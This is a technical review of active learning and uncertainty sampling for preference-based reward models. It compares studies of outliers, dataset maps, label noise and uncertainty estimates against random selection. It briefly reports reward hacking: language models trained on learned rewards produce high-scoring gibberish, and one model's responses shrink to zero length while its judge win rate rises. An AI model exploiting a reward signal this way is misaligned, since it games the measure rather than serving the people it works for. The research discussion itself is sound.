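The most obvious problem is wasted labels. If the model learns nothing from outliers, the first batch from the toy pool has 26 useful labels, compared with 97 in a random batch. Each of the 26 would have to be worth about 3.7 average labels for the ranking to match random sampling. They may well be worth more than average, since they are the most uncertain of the ordinary pairs, but 3.7 times the average would be hard to reach.

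Labels on near ties can also mislead the model. Suppose all 74 outliers in the batch are near ties that pair a longer output with a shorter one, so that each vote gives a push of 0.5 in a random direction. The pushes mostly cancel, but the typical net push grows with the square root of their number. Here it is 0.5 × √74, or about 4.3, towards either longer or shorter outputs, which is about the effect of nine unanimous votes. That is small for 74 labels, but it pushes the model towards a preference that no labeller expressed. *ActiveUltraFeedback* similarly describes comparisons between two strong answers as a noisier training signal than comparisons with a large gap in quality.

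The labelled data also stop resembling the data the model will be used on. Kirsch and colleagues expect performance to suffer as representative items become rarer in the training set. In the toy pool, raising the model's accuracy on all 300 outliers from 50% to 100% would increase its accuracy over the whole pool by only 1.5 percentage points.

Bickford Smith and colleagues tested a similar mismatch with handwritten digits. The task was to tell 1s from 7s, but the pool contained all ten digits in equal numbers, and any other digit was labelled "neither". BALD did worse than a score that counts only information about the relevant predictions, and the gap was much wider than in a test where all ten digits mattered. But a skewed training set isn't always a disadvantage. Kirsch and colleagues cite work by Farquhar and colleagues, who attributed much of active learning's practical success to this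 bias because it can favour models that generalise better.

Finally, labelling an outlier may leave similar pairs with the same high scores. A near tie still has the maximum entropy after the model has learned that votes split evenly. If no scores changed after the first batch from the toy pool, the next 100 pairs would include about 70 more outliers. BALD scores should fall for near ties, but they may stay high for malformed text. If each example is malformed differently, the model learns little about one from labels on another.

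Karamcheti and colleagues describe a "vicious cycle" in Core-Set selection, a method that picks items unlike those already labelled. The model doesn't learn a useful representation of the outliers, so the remaining ones still look different from the labelled data, and the method keeps choosing them.

### Rare pairs that are worth labelling

Rarity alone doesn't cause these problems. A rare pair is worth labelling if its label improves the model's predictions on later pairs. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier trained only on red squares and blue circles. The training data don't determine whether it should sort by colour or by shape. A blue square is unlike anything in the training data, and its label shows which feature the classifier should use.

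A reward model could face the same ambiguity if the correct answer was also the longer one in every labelled pair. A pair with a short correct answer and a long wrong one would be rare, and ensemble members might disagree sharply about it. Its label would be reliable and informative about many other pairs. A rule that rejected every unusual, highly uncertain pair would reject this one too.

Tamkin and colleagues found that pretrained models needed up to five times fewer labels with uncertainty sampling, because the method selected examples that resolved such ambiguities, including ones from rare product categories or with unusual backgrounds. Models without pretraining gained nothing or did worse. The pretrained models represented the relevant attributes in a way that made them much easier to separate, which may be why the examples they were uncertain about were useful. These experiments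 didn't use preference pairs, but reward models usually start from pretrained language models, so they could have the same advantage.

Distance from the rest of the data is a poor test of harm. Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that an input the model is unlikely to meet can still share important features with more typical inputs, so its label is informative about them. In *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages*, Kubík, Šuppa and Takáč (2025) tried selecting the texts furthest from the centre of their cluster, on the theory that these might be boundary cases or unusual viewpoints. With an Icelandic model, this performed about as well as ordinary training while using much less data, though rules based on uncertainty did better. The distant texts therefore didn't ruin the model, but there was no random sample of the same size to compare them with,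 so we can't tell whether they helped.

Even malformed text can be relevant to a reward model. Gleave and Irving note that a language model trained to maximise a learned reward can produce gibberish that scores highly. A reward model used this way will have to score gibberish even if its users never see any. Comparing gibberish with a fluent answer could therefore prevent a serious error, but comparing two kinds of gibberish probably couldn't.

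D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021), in *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, tested whether uncertainty can separate rare examples from noisy ones. They built image datasets in which 20% of the examples were atypical, 20% had randomly shuffled labels and 60% were typical. During training, they ranked the examples by the probability the network assigned to each example's label. The atypical and mislabelled examples overlapped heavily in this ranking and were indistinguishable in it by the end of training.

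The atypical and mislabelled examples separated when the network also trained on flipped and cropped copies of the images. The atypical examples rose in the ranking as the network learned them, while the mislabelled ones mostly stayed at the bottom. Separation was best when the researchers made copies of only the 20% of images with the lowest probabilities. When they copied every image, the mislabelled examples also began to rise late in training, which D'souza and colleagues attributed to the network memorising the wrong labels.

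Four years later, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) still described separating atypical examples from noise as a neglected problem, and warned that models may overfit the noise while failing to learn real variety. The method of D'souza and colleagues is also limited for choosing pairs to label, because it tracks the probability of each example's label and so can identify a harmful pair only after someone has paid to label it.

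## Experiments that traced the failure of active learning to outliers

The best evidence that outliers cause active learning to fail comes from experiments on visual question answering and text classification, most of them published before 2025. None used preference pairs. Each example in these tasks has a label treated as correct, so researchers could find the examples a model failed to learn and repeat the selection without them.

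### No gain over random sampling

In visual question answering, a model receives an image and a question, and picks an answer from a fixed list. Karamcheti and colleagues compared eight ways of selecting questions to label, including random sampling. Least confidence and entropy used a single prediction, while BALD and a second version of entropy used ten predictions made with dropout. The other three were versions of Core-Set selection that compared questions by their language features, their image features or both.

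The experiments tested five models, from logistic regression to LXMERT, a large pretrained network, on four datasets. VQA-2 had a pool of 400,000 questions and 3,130 possible answers, and GQA had 900,000 questions and 1,842 answers. VQA-Sports and VQA-Food were small subsets of VQA-2 with 20 possible answers each. Karamcheti and colleagues started with labels for 5% to 50% of the pool, then revealed the labels of another 10% in each round and retrained the model.

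No method reliably beat random sampling. On VQA-Sports, the active methods did worse than random sampling with LXMERT and about the same as random sampling with BUTD, another strong model. Least confidence did slightly better than random sampling on the two small datasets with an older network, but that network's results also varied the most between training runs. On GQA, active learning matched random sampling or did slightly worse.

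Karamcheti and colleagues designed the experiments to test several familiar explanations for the failure. A model trained on a small starting set can estimate its own uncertainty poorly, so they tried larger sets. Batches can fill up with near copies, so they included Core-Set selection, which favours variety. They used dropout to improve the uncertainty estimates, and built the small datasets in case having thousands of possible answers was the problem. None of these changes gave active learning a consistent advantage. One test left little room for an advantage, though, because when the model started with 200,000 labelled questions from VQA-2, labelling the other 200,000 raised its accuracy by only 2%.

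### Dataset maps

To see what the methods were selecting, Karamcheti and colleagues used dataset maps, a technique from *Dataset Cartography* (2020). To make a map, researchers train a network over several passes through the data and, after each pass, record the probability it gives to the correct answer for each example. The map plots the mean of each example's probabilities, called its confidence, against their standard deviation, called its variability.

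The table gives four invented examples over five passes. Karamcheti and colleagues later used the product of confidence and variability, shown in the last column, to remove outliers.

| Example | Probability of the correct answer | Confidence | Variability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned at once | 0.97, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Learned with setbacks | 0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.9, 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
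| Barely learned | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.075 | 0.016 |
| Never learned | 0.05, 0.08, 0.04, 0.10, 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.022 | 0.0015 |

Karamcheti and colleagues called examples easy if their confidence was at least 0.75, medium if it was at least 0.5 but below 0.75, hard if it was at least 0.25 but below 0.5, and impossible if it was below 0.25. In their datasets, 25% to 30% of the examples had both low confidence and low variability, meaning the model got them wrong throughout training.

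*Dataset Cartography* had found that such examples often correspond to errors in the data. Karamcheti and colleagues thought labelling errors were too rare in visual question answering to account for so many. They read a random sample of 100 hard-to-learn questions from VQA-2 and GQA, and all of them fell into a few groups. In VQA-2, some questions required the model to read text in the image, such as "What is the first word on the black car?" Others required outside knowledge, such as what the symbol on a car's bonnet stands for. In GQA, some questions had several possible answers, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf holds several objects. Others required several steps of reasoning.

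These groups are collective outliers. A question about the writing on a car looks ordinary on its own, because its image and wording are typical. Such questions stand out only as a group, because they all require reading text in images, which the model cannot do. Another thousand labels of the same kind would teach it very little.

The maps also showed when each method selected these questions. Random sampling took them in proportion to their share of the pool. The active methods took a large share of impossible examples early and moved to easier ones only when few impossible ones were left. This could take a while, since 25% to 30% of the VQA-2 pool is 100,000 to 120,000 questions, enough to fill two and a half to three batches.

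### What removing the outliers proved

Karamcheti and colleagues then repeated the experiments after removing from the pool the examples with the lowest product of confidence and variability. When they removed half of the pool, active learning needed a third to a half as many labels as random selection to reach the same accuracy. The advantage was smaller when they removed 25% and smaller still when they removed 10%.

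The benefit grew with the number of examples removed, which is good evidence that those examples caused much of the failure. But the procedure didn't remove only outliers. If 25% to 30% of the examples were hard to learn, at least two fifths of the removed half must have been something else. The product is also low for examples that the model learns at once. In the table above, the example learned at once would be removed before the one barely learned.

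Removing easy examples probably made the test harder for active learning. Random sampling uses many labels on easy examples, whereas uncertainty sampling mostly avoids them, so removing them should help random sampling more. More seriously, Karamcheti and colleagues don't report a control in which they removed the same number of examples at random. Shrinking the pool might reduce the harm by itself, though halving it seems unlikely to account for a two- to threefold gain.

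Two small datasets, VQA-Sports and VQA-Food, also complicate the explanation. They had fewer hard-to-learn examples than the large datasets, but active learning still failed on them. According to Karamcheti and colleagues, the methods picked medium to hard examples from VQA-Sports, and these still reduced accuracy. Active learning can therefore fail even when less than a quarter of the pool is impossible to learn.

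The experiment identifies a cause but doesn't provide a practical way to save labels. A dataset map needs the correct answer for every example, and Karamcheti and colleagues built theirs by training on the entire pool. A team that already had those answers would have no reason to select examples for labelling. Karamcheti and colleagues therefore describe the removal as an analytical tool. A practical method has to guess, without labels, which examples are unlearnable, for example by dropping the most uncertain ones or training a filter to predict learnability.

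Dataset maps would also need changes for preference pairs. If the reward model correctly predicts 0.5 for a near tie, its confidence in the recorded label is also 0.5, which counts as medium on the scale above. The product of confidence and variability would identify this pair if the prediction stayed close to 0.5 throughout training. It might miss the pair if the model gradually memorised the label, because variability would rise.

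### The same test on text

In *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference*, Snijders, Kiela and Margatina (2023) repeated the removal experiment on text. In natural language inference, a model classifies a pair of sentences by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The pool held 60,000 sentence pairs, 20,000 from each of the SNLI, ANLI and WANLI datasets. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, on 500 labelled examples and added 500 more in each of seven rounds. They also tested the model on a fourth dataset, MNLI, which was not in the pool.

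None of the three methods tested (entropy, BALD and one based on diversity) consistently beat random selection. The maps again showed that entropy picked more examples with low confidence than random sampling did. But entropy and BALD started with easy examples and shifted towards hard and impossible ones later, whereas in visual question answering the impossible ones came first. Snijders and colleagues suggest that a model trained on very few labels can't yet identify difficult examples. Their starting set had only 500 examples, compared with about 40,000 in the VQA-2 experiment that started from 10% of the pool.

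Snijders and colleagues then removed the 25% of examples with the lowest products from each dataset. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate entropy and BALD were than random selection after all seven rounds.

| Test set | Entropy, full pool | Entropy, outliers removed | BALD, full pool | BALD, outliers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −1.0 | 0.0 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| ANLI | +0.5 | +0.8 | −1.8 | −0.9 |
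| WANLI | −0.9 | −0.3 | −1.3 | +0.7 |
| MNLI | +1.2 | +3.6 | −0.1 | +1.6 |
| Average | −0.1 | +1.0 | −0.7 | +0.5 |

Removing the outliers helped both methods, as it had in visual question answering, but the effect was much smaller. An average lead of a point or less is small given that individual training runs commonly varied by about a point, and by up to 2.6 on MNLI. The improvement supports the earlier finding but gives little reason to expect large savings on text.

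A second experiment showed more clearly that unlearnable examples are bad training data. Snijders and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on 4,000 examples from chosen levels of difficulty, without active learning. The model scored 86% on SNLI when trained on easy and medium examples, but only 34%, about chance for three labels, when trained on hard and impossible ones. On ANLI, the hardest of the datasets, medium and hard examples gave the best result, 39% against 37% for easy and medium ones. Many impossible examples in SNLI and WANLI had wrong labels or no clear answer. Those in ANLI more often required an inference that the model couldn't make, such as working out from a baseball player's date of birth that he is not in his forties.

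These results also show that the advantage Tamkin and colleagues found for pretrained models does not always hold. RoBERTa-large and LXMERT were both pretrained, but uncertainty sampling gave them no consistent advantage.

### Instability between training runs

An active-learning method can also do worse than random selection when the examples it picks are learnable. Kubík and colleagues cite D'Arcy and Downey's *Limitations of Active Learning With Deep Transformer Language Models* (2022) for two causes of inconsistent results with language models: selecting harmful, unlearnable outliers and selecting examples that make training unstable. D'Arcy and Downey define instability as the variance in test accuracy between models trained on the same data from different random seeds.

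A made-up example shows why the two causes need different treatment. Suppose four models trained on randomly selected data all reach 85% accuracy, while four trained on data selected for uncertainty reach 89%, 89%, 89% and 65%. The second group averages only 83%, so active learning would appear to fail if we compared only averages. But three of its four models did better than any in the first group, and a team that trained several models and kept the best would prefer to select for uncertainty. If outliers were the cause, we would expect all four models to do worse.

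Training several models on each selected set can help separate the effects of unstable training from those of outliers, but it multiplies the computation needed. *Smooth Sailing* (2022) describes instability as a general problem for active learning with pretrained language models, because fine-tuning them is unstable and there is often little labelled data. It proposes a rule for stopping training early that doesn't need a separate set of labelled examples. If instability is the main problem, removing unusual examples from the pool could discard useful data without fixing it.

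### Where uncertainty sampling won

Schröder, Niekler and Potthast (2022), in *Revisiting Uncertainty-based Query Strategies for Active Learning with Transformers*, got a much more favourable result. They tested two pretrained language models, BERT and DistilRoBERTa, on five standard text classification datasets, with tasks such as sorting news stories by topic and deciding whether a film review was positive. Each run started with 25 labelled texts and added 25 at a time until there were 525. The results were averages over five runs.

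| Selection rule | Final accuracy, BERT | Average over all rounds, BERT | Final accuracy, DistilRoBERTa | Average over all rounds, DistilRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 89.9% | 0.861 | 88.4% | 0.853 |
| Entropy | 90.9% | 0.859 | 90.1% | 0.856 |
| Margin | 91.4% | 0.873 | 90.2% | 0.864 |
| Least confidence | 91.7% | 0.866 | 90.4% | 0.860 |

Random selection had the lowest final accuracy on all five datasets with both models. With BERT, least confidence made 18% fewer errors than random selection. The advantage was smaller when averaged over all rounds (the area under the learning curve), and entropy was slightly behind random selection with BERT, partly because random selection did well in the early rounds.

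The differences between the three uncertainty scores deserve less weight than random selection's last place on every dataset, which is harder to explain as chance. Three of the datasets had only two labels, so all three scores rank the examples identically there. Least confidence alone still produced the best result on two of these three datasets, probably because of randomness in training.

The outcome most likely differed because of the data. BERT came close to or above 90% accuracy on most of these datasets after 525 labels, so the pools can't have contained many examples it couldn't learn. In visual question answering, more than a quarter of the pool consisted of such examples. Schröder and colleagues didn't draw dataset maps, so this explanation remains untested. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (2018) had already found that the benefits of active learning don't carry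 over reliably from one model or task to another.

Preference pairs have only two labels, like the easier datasets, but annotators disagree about them so often that the proportion of doubtful examples is closer to that in visual question answering. A good result on film reviews is therefore weak evidence that the same method will work on preference data.

*Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* also reports that a new model trained on data selected for an older one did not consistently beat a model trained on random data. This matters for preference labels, which are expensive and often remain in use after the reward model that helped choose them is replaced. A saving on the first model may therefore be lost on the next.

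### Replications since 2025

Nobody appears to have rerun the visual question answering study with recent models. *Conformal Cross-Modal Active Learning* (2026) still notes that conventional active learning can make pretrained vision-language models worse, but cites earlier work for this. Kubík and colleagues used active learning to improve sentiment classifiers for Maltese, Icelandic and Turkish by up to four points. Their best models all combined it with clustering and a schedule for how much data to use, and they too did not compare their results with a random selection of the same size.

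The closest thing to a replication is *Smart Cuts* (Lan, Menzies and Xu, 2025), which used dataset maps to find security flaws in computer code. Lan and colleagues trained CodeBERT, a language model for code, on one half of a dataset called Big-Vul. They used the map to identify 207 hard-to-learn examples. Removing these raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to flawed and sound code, from 0.485 to 0.588. Removing 207 examples at random raised it to 0.536, so about half of the improvement did not depend on removing the hard-to-learn ones.

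Lan and colleagues then ran active learning on the second half. In each of ten rounds, they picked 125 examples by uncertainty score and automatically discarded the 25 most similar to the hard-to-learn examples from the first half. The average F1 score was 8% higher than with uncertainty sampling alone and 62% higher than with random selection. By these figures, uncertainty sampling without the filter already beat random selection by about 50%, so most of the gain over random selection didn't depend on removing outliers.

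The filter's benefit was less certain in eight further comparisons that Lan and colleagues made with standard active learning, using other models, other datasets and a second selection rule based on clustering. Four of the eight differences were not statistically significant at the 5% level. The tests also appear to treat the ten rounds of a run as independent, even though each round reuses all the earlier training data, so the results look more certain than they are.

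This filter avoids the circularity of the earlier experiments because it never uses the labels of the examples it discards, but it still needs an existing labelled dataset of the same kind. The map came from a training set of very roughly 10,000 labelled functions, and the filter then helped choose 1,000 more.

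## Results of uncertainty sampling on preference data

Uncertainty sampling has usually done about as well as random selection on preference pairs. The earliest large experiment, which used clips of games and simulated robots, had the most favourable results. Later experiments with text have mostly shown little difference between the two methods, with a few gains and some clear losses for uncertainty sampling.

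### Games and simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues selected the pairs of clips on which an ensemble's predictions varied most. Each member of the ensemble was trained on its own random sample of the comparisons collected so far.

Gleave and Irving report that selection made better use of labels in about three quarters of the tasks in these experiments. In some tasks it made the results worse. Christiano and colleagues call the variance score a crude approximation and would have preferred to rank pairs by the expected value of the information in the answer, but they left that to future work.

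A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues went back to choosing clips uniformly at random. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reports that the ensemble's uncertainty estimates had not improved on uniform sampling and had slowed updates to the reward model. Three of the researchers had worked on the 2017 experiments, which included six of the nine games, so unfamiliarity with the method or a new set of tasks can't easily explain the change. However, they used a different learning algorithm and started most of their agents from human demonstrations, and either could have removed the earlier benefit.

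Labelling mistakes are unlikely to explain why the ensemble failed to help. Ibarz and colleagues ran most of their experiments with a program that compared clips by the true game score. If they tested the ensemble with the same program, the labels contained no errors.

### Comparisons of summaries

Gleave and Irving tested uncertainty sampling on text with human labels. Their main reward model had 417 million parameters and started from a small version of the language model Gopher. They compared random selection with least confidence, ensemble variance and Thompson sampling, and trained five models with each rule. No rule did significantly better than random selection after 1,024 or 4,096 labels, either on new Reddit summaries or on summaries of news articles, a type of text absent from the training comparisons.

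The experiment had little chance of detecting a modest reduction in the number of labels needed, though. After training on all 92,858 comparisons, the model agreed with the labellers on 61.8% (±3 points) of the Reddit test pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Going from 4,096 labels to the full set is about 4.5 doublings. If each doubling added the same amount of accuracy, one doubling would add at most 2.6 points. A rule that halved the number of labels needed would therefore have raised accuracy by no more than 2.6 points, a difference that could easily go undetected in five runs.

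Gleave and Irving then checked the uncertainty estimates directly. They trained one model on the full set of human labels and treated its predictions as the true probabilities. They sampled new labels from these probabilities, trained ensembles on some of them, and compared each ensemble's variance on a pair with its actual error. The rank correlation between variance and error rose from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42, so even the largest ensemble's variance explained only about 13% of the variation in error.

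Larger ensembles might do better, and Gleave and Irving suggest thousands of members might be enough. If the correlation kept rising at the same rate with each doubling of ensemble size, 3,000 members would bring it to about 0.54. Training that many language models would cost far more than the labels it might save, so Gleave and Irving propose cheaper substitutes, such as a network that generates the weights of many members from random noise.

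Gleave and Irving conjecture that least confidence failed because label noise masked the uncertainty that a label would reduce. Ensemble variance should avoid this problem, so they mainly attribute its failure to ensemble members that were too similar. In their view, a model has to stay close to its pretrained starting point to learn from few labels, but ensemble members that stay close to the same point hardly differ.

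The paper therefore does not show that outliers cause active learning to fail on preference data. Gleave and Irving did not examine whether the selected pairs were unusual, malformed or impossible to learn. The conjecture about least confidence does overlap with the outlier explanation, because near ties are one source of noisy labels.

### Gains from selecting large reward gaps

Muldrew and colleagues reported better results two years later, but their rule picks the pairs with the largest reward gaps, which is the opposite of uncertainty sampling. They used DPO to train two language models with about 800 million parameters each, one to complete film reviews and the other to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 supplied the labels and judged the results on 1,024 test prompts.

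The table gives the average win rate over nine runs. For reviews, this is how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's text to the original model's. For summaries, the trained model's text was compared with human-written summaries.

| Task | Labels | Random | Output entropy | Largest gap | Entropy, then largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Reviews | 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
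| Reviews | 512 | 84% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Reviews | 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries | 128 | 51% | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| Summaries | 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries | 384 | 55% | 56% | 58% | 59% |
| Summaries | 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

Selecting the largest gaps gained one to six points after the first round. On the summaries, 384 labels chosen this way gave a higher win rate than 512 random ones. The standard errors were mostly about one point or less, so the larger gains are unlikely to be due to chance. Selecting by output entropy stayed within two points of random selection throughout, but this did not test uncertainty about which output the labeller would prefer.

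Muldrew and colleagues also found that the gap rule had selected many pairs on which the model was confidently wrong, as they had hoped. The pairs in random batches were spread fairly evenly over the range of predicted probabilities.

### Larger models and stronger judges

Oh and colleagues tested the combined rule, which applies entropy first and then the largest gap, on four newer language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The tasks covered harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small and fairly weak reward model, to three versions of GPT-5. They averaged each result over three runs.

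Random selection had a higher win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge, and a lower one in the other 10. Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection offers little or no benefit. With the GPT-5 judges, its results were worse than those of random selection.

| Task and model | Judge | Random | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
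| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

Random selection won all six comparisons. These win rates measure how often the judge preferred the trained model to the same model before DPO, so a rate of 49% means that training on the selected pairs did not improve the model.

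Win rates from the weaker judges are poor evidence of quality. In one run with Beaver, a reward model designed for safety, Gemma-2B's average response gradually shrank from 206 characters to zero while its win rate rose above 70%. To detect such failures, Oh and colleagues also measured how much DPO changed each model's accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

The benchmarks gave some support for active selection. On the harmlessness task with Beaver as judge, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points after random selection but none after active selection. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may stabilise fragile models. However, the losses after random selection had a standard deviation of 15.9 points, about what one collapsed run out of three would produce. On the instruction task with DeBERTa as judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points after active selection but gained 1.1 after random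 selection. Three runs are too few to show that either method prevents collapse.

Muldrew and colleagues may have gotten different results because their rule is best suited to the early rounds of training. Their runs used at most 768 labels, while Oh and colleagues built each task from 10,000 examples. The models and judges also differed, so we can't tell from these two papers what caused the contrast.

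### A test of small reward gaps

*COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tests uncertainty sampling more directly. One of its baselines selects the pairs with the smallest gap between implicit rewards. They call this "preference certainty" and attribute it to Muldrew and colleagues, whose rule of that name does the opposite and selects the pairs with the largest gap.

Xu and colleagues trained two models on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and physics questions (WebInstruct). In each of four rounds, GPT-5 was given the correct answers and labelled 300 pairs. The table gives the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly before training and after the fourth round.

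| Model and test | Test questions | Before training | Random | Output entropy | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, GSM8K | 1,319 | 23.5 | 34.6 | 36.6 | 37.3 |
| Llama3-8B, MATH | 5,000 | 4.6 | 12.1 | 12.9 | 11.1 |
| Llama3-8B, WebInstruct | 156 | 7.7 | 9.6 | 10.1 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 1,319 | 88.4 | 93.6 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 5,000 | 69.2 | 70.9 | 70.1 | 70.5 |
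| Qwen3-4B, WebInstruct | 156 | 35.9 | 44.1 | 47.8 | 51.3 |

Selecting the smallest gaps beat random selection in four of the six cases. Its largest lead was 7.1 points on WebInstruct, the smallest test, where that amounts to 11 of 156 questions. The lead held in every round, but each round used the same questions. On MATH, which has over 30 times as many questions, selecting the smallest gaps did slightly worse than random selection with both models. Xu and colleagues averaged their results over three sets of sampled answers, which doesn't measure how much the results would vary if the models were trained again.

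CoAct, the paper's own method, scored highest in all six cases, but it also trains on pairs the model labels itself and new questions it writes. Without these additions, Llama3-8B scored 36.4% on GSM8K, 12.0% on MATH and 13.5% on WebInstruct. Selecting the smallest gaps beat this reduced version of CoAct on two of the three tests, and random selection matched it on MATH. Much of CoAct's advantage therefore seems to come from the extra data.

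### Whether uncertainty estimates have improved

If poor estimates caused the null result in 2022, better ones might reverse it. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty:

- an ensemble of small networks that share the features of one language model
- an ensemble of adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify every layer of the language model
- dropout applied to a model trained with DPO
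- a Bayesian last layer

Each method gives every output an interval of plausible rewards. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two outputs don't overlap. Methods score higher in the comparison if they are often confident when right and rarely confident when wrong. For example, suppose a model predicts 80 of 100 pairs correctly, 60 of them confidently, and gets 20 wrong, five of them confidently. It is confident on 75% of its correct predictions and 25% of its mistakes, a difference of 50 points. The score adjusts this difference to give some weight to overall accuracy.

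No method was consistently best across three training datasets and models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The Bayesian last layer performed best in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of small networks on one dataset. The starting model mattered more than the method. The two methods that keep the language model's features fixed improved considerably when they started from a model already trained to predict preferences.

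That finding weakens the case for using uncertainty sampling to save labels, because the preference-trained starting models had already learned from about 26 million labelled pairs. A team could use such a model to choose pairs for a new task, but the saving would depend on those existing labels. Larger models also brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

*RewardUQ* evaluates the uncertainty estimates on a fixed set of pairs and does not use them to choose new pairs to label. Its results show that the choice of model can improve the estimates, but it is unclear whether the improvement is enough to beat random selection.

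### Label noise and outliers

Label noise is a plausible reason why least confidence failed in Gleave and Irving's experiment. The model was well calibrated, so when it predicted 60%, it was right about 60% of the time, but selecting the pairs it was most uncertain about still didn't help. This would happen if many of those pairs were uncertain because labellers disagreed about them.

Noise can't explain the other results as easily. Accurate ensemble variance would be low for near ties, yet selecting pairs by variance also failed to beat random selection. Ibarz and colleagues saw no benefit from their ensemble in a project that mostly used error-free labels. Even with error-free labels, some pairs can be uninformative, because two clips from a game with rare rewards often both earn zero reward.

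The results of Xu and colleagues slightly support the noise explanation. GPT-5 had access to the correct answers, so its labels should have been more reliable than human judgements of summaries, and selecting small gaps did somewhat better with its labels. But reliable labels didn't produce a gain on MATH. One reason may be that Llama3-8B answered only about 12% of those questions correctly. If its answers were independent, both would be wrong in about 77% of pairs, and the labeller would have to choose between two wrong answers.

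The evidence for outliers in the narrower sense, meaning unusual or unlearnable pairs, is even weaker. Neither Gleave and Irving nor Oh and colleagues report what share of the selected pairs were malformed or depended on missing facts. The removal experiments on images and text make outliers a plausible cause, but none of these studies repeated them with preference pairs.

### Poor uncertainty estimates

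Gleave and Irving measured a weak correlation between variance and error, which is direct evidence for this explanation. Even with this weak correlation, the pair with the highest variance out of 16 would have an error about 0.6 standard deviations above average if variance and error were normally distributed. Poor estimates would therefore reduce the benefit without removing it, unless the pairs with the largest errors were also hard to learn from.

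Their argument for blaming the estimates also relies on the success of ensemble variance in 2017, which suggested that the rule itself was sound. They don't consider the 2018 project that abandoned the same rule, although Irving co-authored it. Similarity between ensemble members that share a pretrained language model can't explain that earlier failure, because the Atari reward models were small image networks.

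### Pairs that are about equally useful

Gleave and Irving think that random selection may be hard to beat on summaries because the task is so narrow. Oh and colleagues suggest something similar about pairs written by the model being trained. They think these pairs are already so relevant that the model learns well from a random sample.

The accuracy figures for the summaries support this explanation, at least for least confidence. A well-calibrated model that is right 62% of the time must give its favoured summary a probability of about 62% on average, so most pairs are fairly close to even. A label on a pair predicted at 0.5 produces a gradient of size 0.5 on the score gap. At 0.62, the average size is 2 × 0.62 × 0.38, or 0.47. Choosing the most uncertain pair instead of a typical one would therefore increase the gradient by only about 6%.

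Even so, the pairs can't all be equally useful. Melo and colleagues later reported needing fewer labels on the same Reddit comparisons with a rule that also spreads each batch over different prompts. Muldrew and colleagues' gains likewise depended on some pairs being more useful than others. Pairs with similar uncertainty may differ in other ways that matter, such as how much they overlap with the pairs already labelled.

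### Strong pretrained models

Oh and colleagues also argue that modern language models already have most of the knowledge they need, so preference training only has to adjust their style. If so, almost any sample of pairs would be enough. Xu and colleagues similarly observe that the choice of method matters less for stronger models. On GSM8K, the gap between the best and worst methods after the last round was 9.0 points for Llama3-8B but only 1.3 for Qwen3-4B.

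Room for improvement may matter more than the model's strength. Before training, Qwen3-4B answered 88% of the GSM8K questions correctly, but only 36% of the WebInstruct questions. On WebInstruct, the gap between methods was 9.8 points for Qwen3-4B and 6.4 for the weaker Llama3-8B. In classification, Tamkin and colleagues found that pretraining made uncertainty sampling more useful.

If random selection already taught the models nearly everything they could learn, active selection should have tied with it. But Oh and colleagues also report losses, including one of 19 points with Qwen3-1.7B on harmlessness. In those cases, the actively selected pairs must have been worse for training, at least by the judge's standard. This may be because the entropy step favoured prompts with long answers, but Oh and colleagues did not test this.

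### An experiment to separate the explanations

Gleave and Irving propose finding an upper limit for active learning by repeatedly adding the labelled pairs that most improve accuracy on held-out data. This wouldn't save any labels, because it needs them in advance, but it would show how much better than random a selection could be. The final test would need a separate set of pairs, because the search could pick labels that happened to suit the held-out data.

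If the best selection barely beat a random one, the cause would be the pool or the pretrained model, and repeating the search with a weaker starting model could help show which. If the best selection did much better, further runs could change one condition at a time.

| Change | Explanation supported if selection then beats random |
|---|---|
| Give every pair its more probable label instead of a randomly sampled vote | Label noise |
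| Rank pairs by the model's actual error instead of ensemble variance | Poor uncertainty estimates |
| Remove unlearnable pairs, and compare this with removing the same number at random | Outliers |

The first two changes need no new human labels. The model that Gleave and Irving trained on the full dataset could supply both the true probabilities and the simulated votes. Repeated training would be the larger burden. Their margin of 3 points from five runs implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 points between runs. With that much variation, reliably detecting a one-point difference between two rules would take about 90 runs of each. Starting both rules from the same labels and random seeds could reduce that number.

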